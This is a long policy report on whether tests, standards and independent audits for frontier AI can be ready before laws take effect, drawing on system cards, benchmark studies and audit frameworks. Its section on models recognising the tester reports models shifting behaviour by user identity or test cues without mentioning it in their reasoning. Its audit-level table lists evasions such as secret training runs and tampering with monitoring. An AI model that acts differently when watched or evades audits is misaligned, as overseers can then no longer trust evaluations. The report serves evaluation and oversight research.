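# Can AI safety standards be built in time for binding law? The record of aviation, medicines, cybersecurity and AI itself

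## The dispute, and what a law needs from a technical standard

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them, and several governments are writing binding rules for these developers. Many of the rules depend on testing. Regulators need reliable evidence of whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, but researchers are still working out how to run such tests. An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 nonetheless requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 1 January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

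AI companies, trade associations, researchers and legislators disagree about whether the test methods can be ready by dates like that one, and whether the law should wait for them. Aviation, medicine and computer security faced versions of the same problem, and how long their test methods took to develop is some of the best evidence available.

### Four terms and a bicycle helmet

An evaluation is a test procedure that measures what a model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. The equivalent for a bicycle helmet is a drop test, in which a technician straps the helmet to a metal head, drops both onto an anvil and measures how abruptly the head stops. A best practice is a way of working that leading practitioners follow, whether or not anyone has written it down as a standard. Careful helmet makers might, for instance, test a sample from every batch. A technical standard is a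 published, agreed document that sets out how to build, test or manage something. A helmet standard specifies the drop height, the shape of the anvil and the largest shock the head may take, so that different laboratories run the same test. Third-party assessment is testing or auditing by a body independent of the developer, such as a laboratory that the helmet company does not own.

People in AI policy often use "standard" more loosely. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) adopts a definition that covers "a variety of rules and norms in everyday use", which would include many that no committee has agreed on. "Third-party assessment" is used just as loosely. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes outsiders who check a developer's safety conclusions by a different method from those who only provide expertise or extra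 staff during busy testing periods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the founding framework of an institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has a more demanding definition: rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. These differences matter once a statute uses the terms. Bogen (2025) warned in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that vague terms permit "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but misses the real risks.

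### How a standard gets into law

The most direct way for a law to use a technical standard is to copy it into the statute or cite it by title and edition. A helmet law, for example, could cite a standard and make it illegal to sell a helmet that fails its drop test. Manufacturers then know exactly which test their helmets must pass. But the law keeps that edition, including any mistakes in the test, until somebody amends it.

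European product law usually works by presumption instead. The statute states a requirement in general terms (the helmet must protect the head), and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a document on how to meet it. When the Commission cites that document in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Anyone who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use another method but must then show for itself that the product complies. Committees can revise the standard without reopening the statute, which helps in a fast-moving field. The weakness is that legal duties can begin before the standard exists. The standards for the EU's AI Act are running late. In the meantime, developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of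 practice, which companies and experts help to draft, to show that they meet their legal duties.

Legislators can also write a general phrase and leave regulators and courts to fill it in. Article 55 of the AI Act requires model evaluation under standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the regulation gives little guidance beyond those words. The Illinois law calls for auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Such a phrase never goes out of date, because its meaning changes with the profession's practice, but it works only if the profession has some agreed practices. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*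 (Krywko, September 2026) reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of frontier AI involves. What the Illinois law requires in practice will therefore depend heavily on what auditors, developers and state officials come to accept before 2028.

Whether a standard is ready therefore depends partly on the legal route. A standard that a statute copies has to be right on the day of enactment. One that supports a presumption has to be available before the duties take effect. If the law uses only a general phrase, no single document is needed as long as practitioners broadly agree.

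### What makes a standard mature, and how to time it

A published standard can still be a poor one. A mature standard has four marks: a written procedure, results that other testers can repeat, a shown link to safety in use, and enough competent assessors to do the work. The link to safety is the easiest to overlook. A helmet drop test could have clear instructions and give the same number in every laboratory, yet be of little use to a buyer if the injuries in real crashes came mostly from the head twisting and the test measured only how fast the head stopped. Somebody has to compare test results with what happens to riders. The supply of assessors also matters, because a law that covers every helmet on the market is hard to enforce with two laboratories.

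These stages rarely happen at the same time, so describing how long a standard took requires three durations. The dates in the last column are invented.

| Duration | From | To | A helmet standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first standard | The decision that starts the drafting (a law, mandate, call or committee) | The first published text | 1990 to 1993: 3 years |
| Time to binding use | The first published text | The day a law or regulator enforces it | 1993 to 1995: 2 years |
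| Time to maturity | The first published text | The version that has all four marks | 1993 to 2008: 15 years |

Counting from 1990, the helmet standard can accurately be said to have taken three, five or eighteen years. Someone who thinks standards come quickly can cite the three and an opponent can cite the eighteen, even if they agree on all the facts. The invented law also bound manufacturers for thirteen years before the standard was mature. Much of the argument over AI is about whether a gap like that is acceptable, and what a regulator should do in the meantime.

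### The case for mandatory testing now

The best-known call for immediate testing is *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) by Dario Amodei, whose own company would have to undergo it. Amodei proposes modelling AI regulation on agencies like the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers might be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

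Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had favoured milder laws until then. According to the essay, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law could easily have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. In a March 2024 statement quoted in the California committee's analysis, the company said it expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually but thought the right standards would take years of iteration to find.

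Amodei says the evidence of danger has changed. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier systems pose serious risks to cybersecurity, and Amodei thinks biological risks may follow soon. Legislation is slow, and Amodei worries that even the current burst of legislative activity is at least a year behind the technology. This argument about the danger of waiting doesn't depend on whether the tests are now good, and the essay spends little time on that question.

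Anthropic's accompanying legislative framework partly addresses the practical question. According to The Decoder's article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Within six months, each would have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator's main task would be to read the developer's own risk report, examine the models and publish a judgement on whether the report is adequate and its reasoning sound. An expert can begin such a review without an agreed pass mark, but blocking a release is harder without one because somebody has to decide where unacceptable risk begins. The framework also calls for government to publish standards for evaluators, consider licensing them and help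 fund new organisations, so it does not assume that the profession is already established.

Others reach a similar conclusion because they are dissatisfied with disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's transparency law, SB 53, lacks a robust requirement for outside verification, and that officials may enforce it only in egregious cases.

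### The case that the tests cannot yet carry legal weight

Four trade associations put the objection most bluntly in 2025, when they opposed a California bill on AI auditors. In their letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association called the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and wrote that it lacked comprehensive standards for audit procedures, a robust framework for auditors' conduct, and enough resources for audits this complex. In 2026 the Chamber objected to a draft of another bill, SB 813, that would have had a seven-member state commission write standards. It argued that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years, and that seven people could not have the expertise to replace them.

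These associations represent companies that would bear the cost of audits, but organisations with no such stake describe much the same gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) finds AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that small choices in experimental design can produce very different results when researchers evaluate an AI system's values, which is a failure of repeatability. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI systems "an open technical and policy challenge". Evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, developers cannot easily foresee how people will use a system, and experts agree little on which risks matter most or how they would arise.

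An immature test is not necessarily better than none, because legal weight changes what a test does. Once a certificate satisfies a regulator, companies have reason to aim at the certificate, and the people who sell the assessment have reason to keep it as it is. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center warns that a badly designed regime could protect AI companies more than it protects the public. It does not oppose outside assessment, but it worries that legislators could easily get the design wrong.

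Albergotti (2026) argues in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that laws on frontier testing go out of date almost immediately, even when legislators hurry. Potarazu, writing in the *American Bazaar*, doubts that the science needed for such testing exists, because AI has no single test comparable to a car's crash test or a drug's clinical trial. For Potarazu, the central question is whether anyone can understand what they are testing, and voluntary transparency and structured evaluation would be acceptable in the meantime.

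Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, shares the objection but offers an alternative. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* reports his complaint that the testing programme in a June 2026 executive order is voluntary on paper but works as an approval regime in practice, and that developers have no idea what would get a model cleared. Ball wants certified auditors to examine each company against its own published safety framework instead. That avoids the need for an agreed test of a model, but the audit is only as demanding as the framework the company wrote. Ball (2025), *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, earlier proposed optional certification that would protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse.

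### The case for letting the law draw the standards out

One can accept nearly all of this and still conclude that the law should go first, on the view that tests and testers remain scarce because nobody has to use them. The California committee's staff read the trade associations' letter in roughly this way. They concluded that the main obstacle to independent oversight was the lack of a framework for who may audit, by which standards and with what accountability, which a statute can supply. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the commission in the draft of SB 813, arguing that technical requirements written into a statute may be obsolete before they take effect, whereas a standing body can keep revising them. California enacted a different version in September 2026. It requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028, according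 to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California State Senate's site.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes how the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, might build expertise in testing AI outside the companies that develop it. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. A legal requirement for independent verification would give engineers, security researchers and auditors an independent field to work in. Insurers might follow, since they now have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risk. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* argues that a mandatory federal programme would likewise build the government's technical capacity to assess AI systems, which it now lacks.

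The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed a version called "regulatory markets", in which the state sets the safety outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators and makes developers buy oversight from one of them. The aim is for the regulators to compete to find better methods, though they could also compete by being lenient. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. The industry may produce a rival arrangement. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body to test advanced models before deployment. The talks followed a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers.

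A statutory deadline does not guarantee that anybody will meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after the US passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of the "critical" incidents that companies must report. Its commentary also examines a proposed federal framework that would require a government centre to evaluate each model before release, but would let the developer go ahead if the centre ran out of time. The requirement would therefore bind only as far as the centre's staff and tools allowed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes phasing the duties in to reduce the problem. Companies would first share the results of their own safety tests, independent bodies would take over more of the testing as the methods developed, and only later might regulators decide whether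 a model could be released.

### The evidence dilemma

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, November 2026) describes an evidence dilemma for policymakers. AI changes so fast that acting too early may entrench policies that do not work, while acting too late may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report presents California's SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma, because developers choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, public bodies check the claims, and later laws can draw on what both have learned. The name of this approach, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Developers face a smaller version of the dilemma. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) concludes that current public benchmarks cannot demonstrate compliance with the EU's rules, but that companies cannot wait for perfect ones.

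The dilemma gets harder the longer a usable standard takes to develop. Waiting two years does little harm, but waiting twenty means going without a standard for so long that it matters more how easily a regulator can correct a poor first version. People in AI policy have looked to other industries for an answer. CSET's *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023) reports on workshops that two Washington research centres held in the autumn of 2022 on how several industries had developed their standards. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offered to pay for case studies of safety standards in other fields. Karnofsky suspected that standards often take a very long time to form and spread, and hoped that AI could "speedrun" the process by learning from earlier ones. He asked for failures as well as successes, and especially for fields in which an assessor had to do more than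 work through a checklist. The request produced several dozen studies.

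## Tests of frontier AI models at the end of 2026

AI companies describe their safety tests in system cards, long documents they publish with each new model. The card Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 describes one of its tests for biological weapons in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

### From a feared weapon to a decision

Anthropic's safety policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model and restricts it accordingly, so the question in September was whether it had reached CB-2.

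Anthropic uses harmless tasks that call for some of the skills needed to build a weapon, since nobody can test a model by having it build one. In one task, designed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, the model receives RNA sequences (RNA is a close relative of DNA), each with a score from an unidentified laboratory measurement. The model has to predict the scores of further sequences, then design new ones that would score as high as possible. The sequences are unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Anthropic calls the task a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator. Many routes to a new weapon include designing a biological sequence, but all of them also involve many other steps.

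A low score means little without good elicitation, the evaluators' term for drawing out a model's full ability. In this test, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, scientific software and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and it made eight attempts. In a separate condition, it also received eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, with 24 hours and two million tokens to improve on them. Refusals can also hide a model's ability, so for several of its other biology tests Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without the usual safety training. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

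Dyno graded the results with the rubric it uses for people. The prediction score is a rank correlation, which equals 1 if the model puts the test sequences in exactly the right order. The design score is the true function of the best sequence the model proposed. Since 2018, 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology have attempted the same task. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic set two thresholds for the model's average score: the 75th percentile of these people's scores and the best human score. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold on both measures and beat the 90th percentile on prediction. One of its eight attempts also outscored the best human on prediction.

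Anthropic nonetheless decided that the model had not reached CB-2, because passing either mark doesn't trigger anything by itself. The decision drew on several kinds of evidence, including red teaming, in which experts tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. The biology experts rated that help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and none rated the model level with a world-leading specialist. Anthropic found that the model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreported scientific findings, and wrote overconfident laboratory plans. The company still applied the wider biology restrictions it had introduced for the previous Mythos model.

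Another exercise is harder to reconcile with that decision. Five biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant pathologists' plans from those of general microbiologists, and the best microbiologist's team beat a plant pathologist's team on every measure. Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise agreed that the microbiologists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, though the plant pathologists still caught some technical problems that the model missed. If the threshold is whether a model can replace an expert, the result depends a good deal on which expert and which task the testers choose.

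*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but finds that it depends on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. It also estimates that the people who took the RNA test had two to ten times the model's resources, because a million tokens cost only $50. The model might have scored higher with a larger budget.

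The judgement has also become harder to make. In June 2026, Anthropic described its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold but asks what result would have crossed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Someone has to decide how to weigh those two figures, and Mowshowitz calls such assessments "a function of vibes".

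A numerical threshold leaves less room for that, but it still leaves some. To judge whether AI has dramatically accelerated its own research, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR, an independent testing organisation, estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times.

### What the standards bodies have written down

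The RNA test has a written procedure, which is the first mark of a mature standard, but the procedure belongs to one company and other developers are not obliged to use it. Official bodies have mostly published management standards rather than test methods. A management standard sets out the processes a company should have, such as who assesses risks and who signs off a release, while a test method specifies what a laboratory should do with a model and how to score the result.

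Management standards are well advanced. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. In 2023, the international bodies ISO and IEC published guidance on AI risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and a standard for AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001). Independent certifiers can audit a company against ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those certifiers. A company could be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 even if nobody had measured whether its models can help make a weapon.

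Much less has been published on test methods. An ISO/IEC technical report on testing AI-based systems dates from 2020, before chatbots like ChatGPT. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a draft guide to testing language models with automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The draft offers voluntary advice on how to choose, run and report these tests, but sets no pass mark. The Frontier Model Forum records best practice in its reports on how member companies assess dangerous capabilities.

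The time these documents took can be measured from an executive order of October 2023, which told NIST to develop guidance and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as priorities. NIST published draft guidelines on how developers should manage the risk of misuse nine months later. CAISI's draft on benchmark testing took 27 months, and by then a new administration had revoked the order. Neither draft has reached maturity yet.

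*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds the same gap in the EU's AI Act, the NIST framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention. It reports that none of them specifies a tolerable failure rate or a technical method for checking that a system meets one.

For now, companies set many of the safety rules themselves, in their own policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* compared the policies of seven large developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with recent laws. As a group, the policies fully covered information security, but only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence on them. The EU's code of practice fully covered information security, deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour.

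### Whether another tester would get the same result

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on how much a safety score depends on the test. The researchers took five popular benchmarks that measure how readily a model goes along with harmful requests. Each has a set of prompts and a scorer, usually another language model with instructions on what counts as unsafe. They ran all five sets of prompts on 13 open-source models, then graded every answer with all five scorers.

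The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer rated about 97% of the answers to its prompts unsafe. The other four scorers rated 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as a failure, while the strictest of the others requires specific harmful details. Because the scorers define "unsafe" differently, these results don't show that two laboratories would get different results from identical instructions. But a law requiring that less than 20% of a model's answers be unsafe would mean little until someone chose the scorer.

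The choice also affected which models looked safer. The best and worst models mostly kept their ranks, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 ranks depending on the test. Changing the scorer altered the results more than changing the prompts did, though the researchers call that comparison suggestive because it covers only 13 models. The models were also fairly small, and the benchmarks measure willingness to help with harm, whereas the RNA task measures ability.

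Anthropic's system card contains a smaller example, from a test of practical virology knowledge. The company updated the test's software to work better with newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 under the old version and 0.55 under the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not regard differences of this size as meaningful, which seems right, but with a legal limit of 0.57 the update would have moved Opus 5 below the limit and Mythos 5 above it. Human graders can disagree by much more. Two of the three chemistry experts rated the help from Mythos 5.1 as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

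Many published tests don't report enough to show whether a difference in results is real. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that draws on their data.

### Models that recognise the tester

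Unlike a helmet, an AI model may behave differently in a laboratory depending on who is testing it. In *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 study from the research group Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether models change their behaviour according to who they think they are talking to. This matters in practice because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, puts a logged-in user's email address into the text the model reads.

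The researchers gave Claude models 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. The models worked on tasks whose answers shouldn't depend on the user. They predicted their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded other answers and responded to borderline requests. For each identity, the models completed 100 items per task set-up.

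The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. Some individuals produced much larger shifts. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, that confidence fell by 5 percentage points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to do so.

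Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. Confidence fell in 22 of the 24, with statistical significance in 16. But in a full repeat on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky caused the largest overall shift and Askell ranked 45th.

A tester is unlikely to catch this by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The Claude models in the main experiment mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials. Older models mentioned it far more often (64% of the time for GLM-4.6), but most newer ones have nearly stopped, although the effects on behaviour remain. A smaller project, *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, similarly found in 32,000 runs of six models that signs in the prompt that it was a test predicted changes in refusals more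 reliably than anything the models wrote about being tested.

None of the shifts that Transluce found was obviously harmful, but they complicate official testing because an inspector who logs in from a government address may not see the behaviour that an ordinary customer would. Inspectors could disguise or vary their identities. That is harder when a model can identify some authors from their writing style alone, as the Transluce researchers say current models can.

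### Whether a good score means a safe model

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether the benchmarks measure what their designers intended. If two benchmarks both measure bias, for example, they should rank the models in a similar order. But the rankings from safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. BBQ, a well-known bias test, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. It is often the only bias test developers report when they release a commercial model.

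The tests may agree weakly because some of them are bad, or because "bias" and "safety" each cover several things that deserve separate tests. Desai and colleagues point out that their method cannot always tell which explanation is right, because researchers have no validated benchmark to compare the others with. Either would be a problem for a regulator, since a requirement to "test for bias" would not determine which models pass.

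Developers have run into the same difficulty with tests for dangerous capabilities. One of Anthropic's biology tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that could get past the checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA and assemble into a dangerous virus. Automatic grading may reject some designs that would work and pass some that would not, and checking would mean making the viruses, which no responsible laboratory would do for a product test. Anthropic now doubts that the results meaningfully indicate whether the designs would work, and it plans to drop the test.

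Realistic trials are difficult even when the subject is harmless. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user is unsure. Earlier research had relied almost entirely on questions written by researchers or machines, such as "Are you a robot?" UK AISI instead asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would try to find out, and collected 3,152 questions in five languages. Only 31% of people asked directly. UK AISI put such questions to 17 text models and six speech models, and reports that the wording and the context of the conversation affected the results more than the choice of model did. A test that used only direct questions could therefore have misrepresented every model in the study.

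Deliberate searches for bad behaviour have the opposite bias, towards finding failures. Anthropic warns that the failure rates from its own searches are only rough, because researchers kept adjusting the scenarios until something interesting went wrong. The details of a scenario may also trigger failures more easily in one model than in another. Such a search can establish that a failure is possible.

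Safety engineers have a broader objection to relying on tests at release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aerospace engineers develop a safety case from the start of a design until the system goes out of service. Researchers studying safety cases for frontier AI have mostly concentrated on deployment and argued that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues say aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, of which testing is one step. They want an AI developer's safety case to include choices about training data and methods, and what happens after release. A regulator that followed this advice would need records of how a company built its model as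 well as the model's test scores.

### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure

Some failures matter even if they are very rare, and a tester can calculate how many trials it takes to rule them out. Suppose a model fails dangerously in a fraction p of cases and the tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a test with no failures lets the tester exclude a failure rate above p with 95% confidence. For small p, this takes about 3/p trials, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

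| Failure rate to exclude | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A single failure raises the second figure from 30,000 to about 47,000. Each model attempted the RNA task eight times, and eight trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 31%.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a product with hundreds of millions of users. If they made ten million risky requests in a year, the model would fail about a thousand times. A computer can run 30,000 short prompts cheaply, but repeating a 16-hour expert exercise 30,000 times would take 480,000 hours, or around 240 working years for each participant's role.

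The rule also assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to 30,000, because a model that handles the first correctly will probably handle most of the others. People who want to misuse a model keep trying until something works and then tell others, so their requests aren't a random sample.

Levy and Perl propose a way for regulators to turn such statistics into a certificate. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. Software would then estimate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, without access to its inner workings. The proposal is inspired by aviation, where the limit for the most critical functions is one failure in a billion hours. Much of its appeal is that public officials decide how much risk is tolerable, while engineers only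 measure whether a system meets the limit.

The method needs fewer trials because it measures near misses. For an image classifier, the software makes many small random changes to a picture and records the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer each time. It fits a bell curve to those values, after transforming them if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. A companion tool averages the results over many pictures and calculates a margin of error. In small neural networks that allowed an exact calculation, the estimates came within 1% of the true values. Levy and Perl demonstrated the certificate on an automatic braking system.

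This method would be difficult to apply to frontier AI. The estimate of a very rare failure depends on the far end of the fitted curve, where there are few or no observations. The margin of error is also a problem because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that needs about 150 million samples to guarantee that an average of scores between 0 and 1 is accurate to within 1 in 10,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption does not always hold, for example when language models are faced with random typing errors. They also exclude deliberate attacks, whereas most tests for help with weapons are about people trying to cause harm.

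### Assessors and the four assurance levels

The last mark of a mature standard is having enough competent assessors. Outside assessors do test frontier models, but usually on the developer's terms. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, access to non-public information normally depends on individually negotiated contracts that are rarely public, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Developers do have legitimate reasons to limit access. An assessor with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, holds something that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal.

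Outside testing covers some risks better than others. Anthropic let outside groups examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for some risks, including dangerous autonomous behavior. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds no disclosed outside check of the biological and chemical findings and calls this highly concerning.

Brundage and co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to make clear how much a given audit can establish. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

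| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; they query the model and see a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety measures | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, decision records and staff | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; secret training; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
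| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

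The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit and $1 million or more for a level 2 audit. Several million dollars a year for the upper levels would be a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

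The upper levels are out of reach because auditors would need to know what a company has not shown them. At level 3, they would have to account for essentially all of the company's computing power to be sure it was not secretly training another model. That requires reliable records of what each cluster of chips was doing, preferably with cryptographic proof that nobody has altered them. Level 4 adds checks on the chips, in case someone has tampered with the hardware producing the records. These tools are still research projects. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried a secure system that lets each side run an evaluation without exposing its secrets to the other, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

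Level 3 also has demanding organisational requirements: several accredited auditors, payment from someone other than the audited company, and authority to examine any system or decision. The paper asks the industry to create an accreditation scheme for frontier AI auditors, and asks governments to set up a body to oversee them. Its estimates of early and late 2027 assume that large investments begin soon, and it describes both as uncertain.

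A level 1 audit supports much weaker conclusions. It might find no sign in three weeks of testing that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but it could not rule out that the company was using a more dangerous model internally.

### Tests that are already usable

The case for relying on existing tests is strongest in cybersecurity. When a model tries to exploit a software flaw, the exploit either works or fails, and a computer can check the result. The task is also close to the harm itself, because breaking into a copy of a real program involves much of what an attacker would do. Designing a good RNA sequence, by contrast, is one of the many skills that a weapons project would need.

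Cyber tests also distinguish between models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as developing exploits, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model equalled or surpassed Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test included. A regulator could conclude from results like these that a new model needs at least the safeguards of an earlier one, even if nobody agrees on an absolute limit. The results are weaker evidence of whether a model would succeed against a company whose security staff are watching and can respond.

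Other tests have some of the same advantages when they measure something definite. In the experiment by Khan and Hadfield-Menell, benchmarks ranked models similarly for concrete harms such as fraud, but not for hate or privacy, where context matters more. The scorer that required specific harmful details gave the most stable results across sets of prompts.

A positive result is also much easier to defend than a negative one. A model that writes a working exploit can write exploits, even if the benchmark is flawed. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. Existing tests are therefore better suited to triggering extra safeguards than to certifying that a model is safe. A law could require restrictions on any model that passes a given cyber test, and an imperfect test would still do some good as long as nobody treated failure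 as proof that the model is safe.

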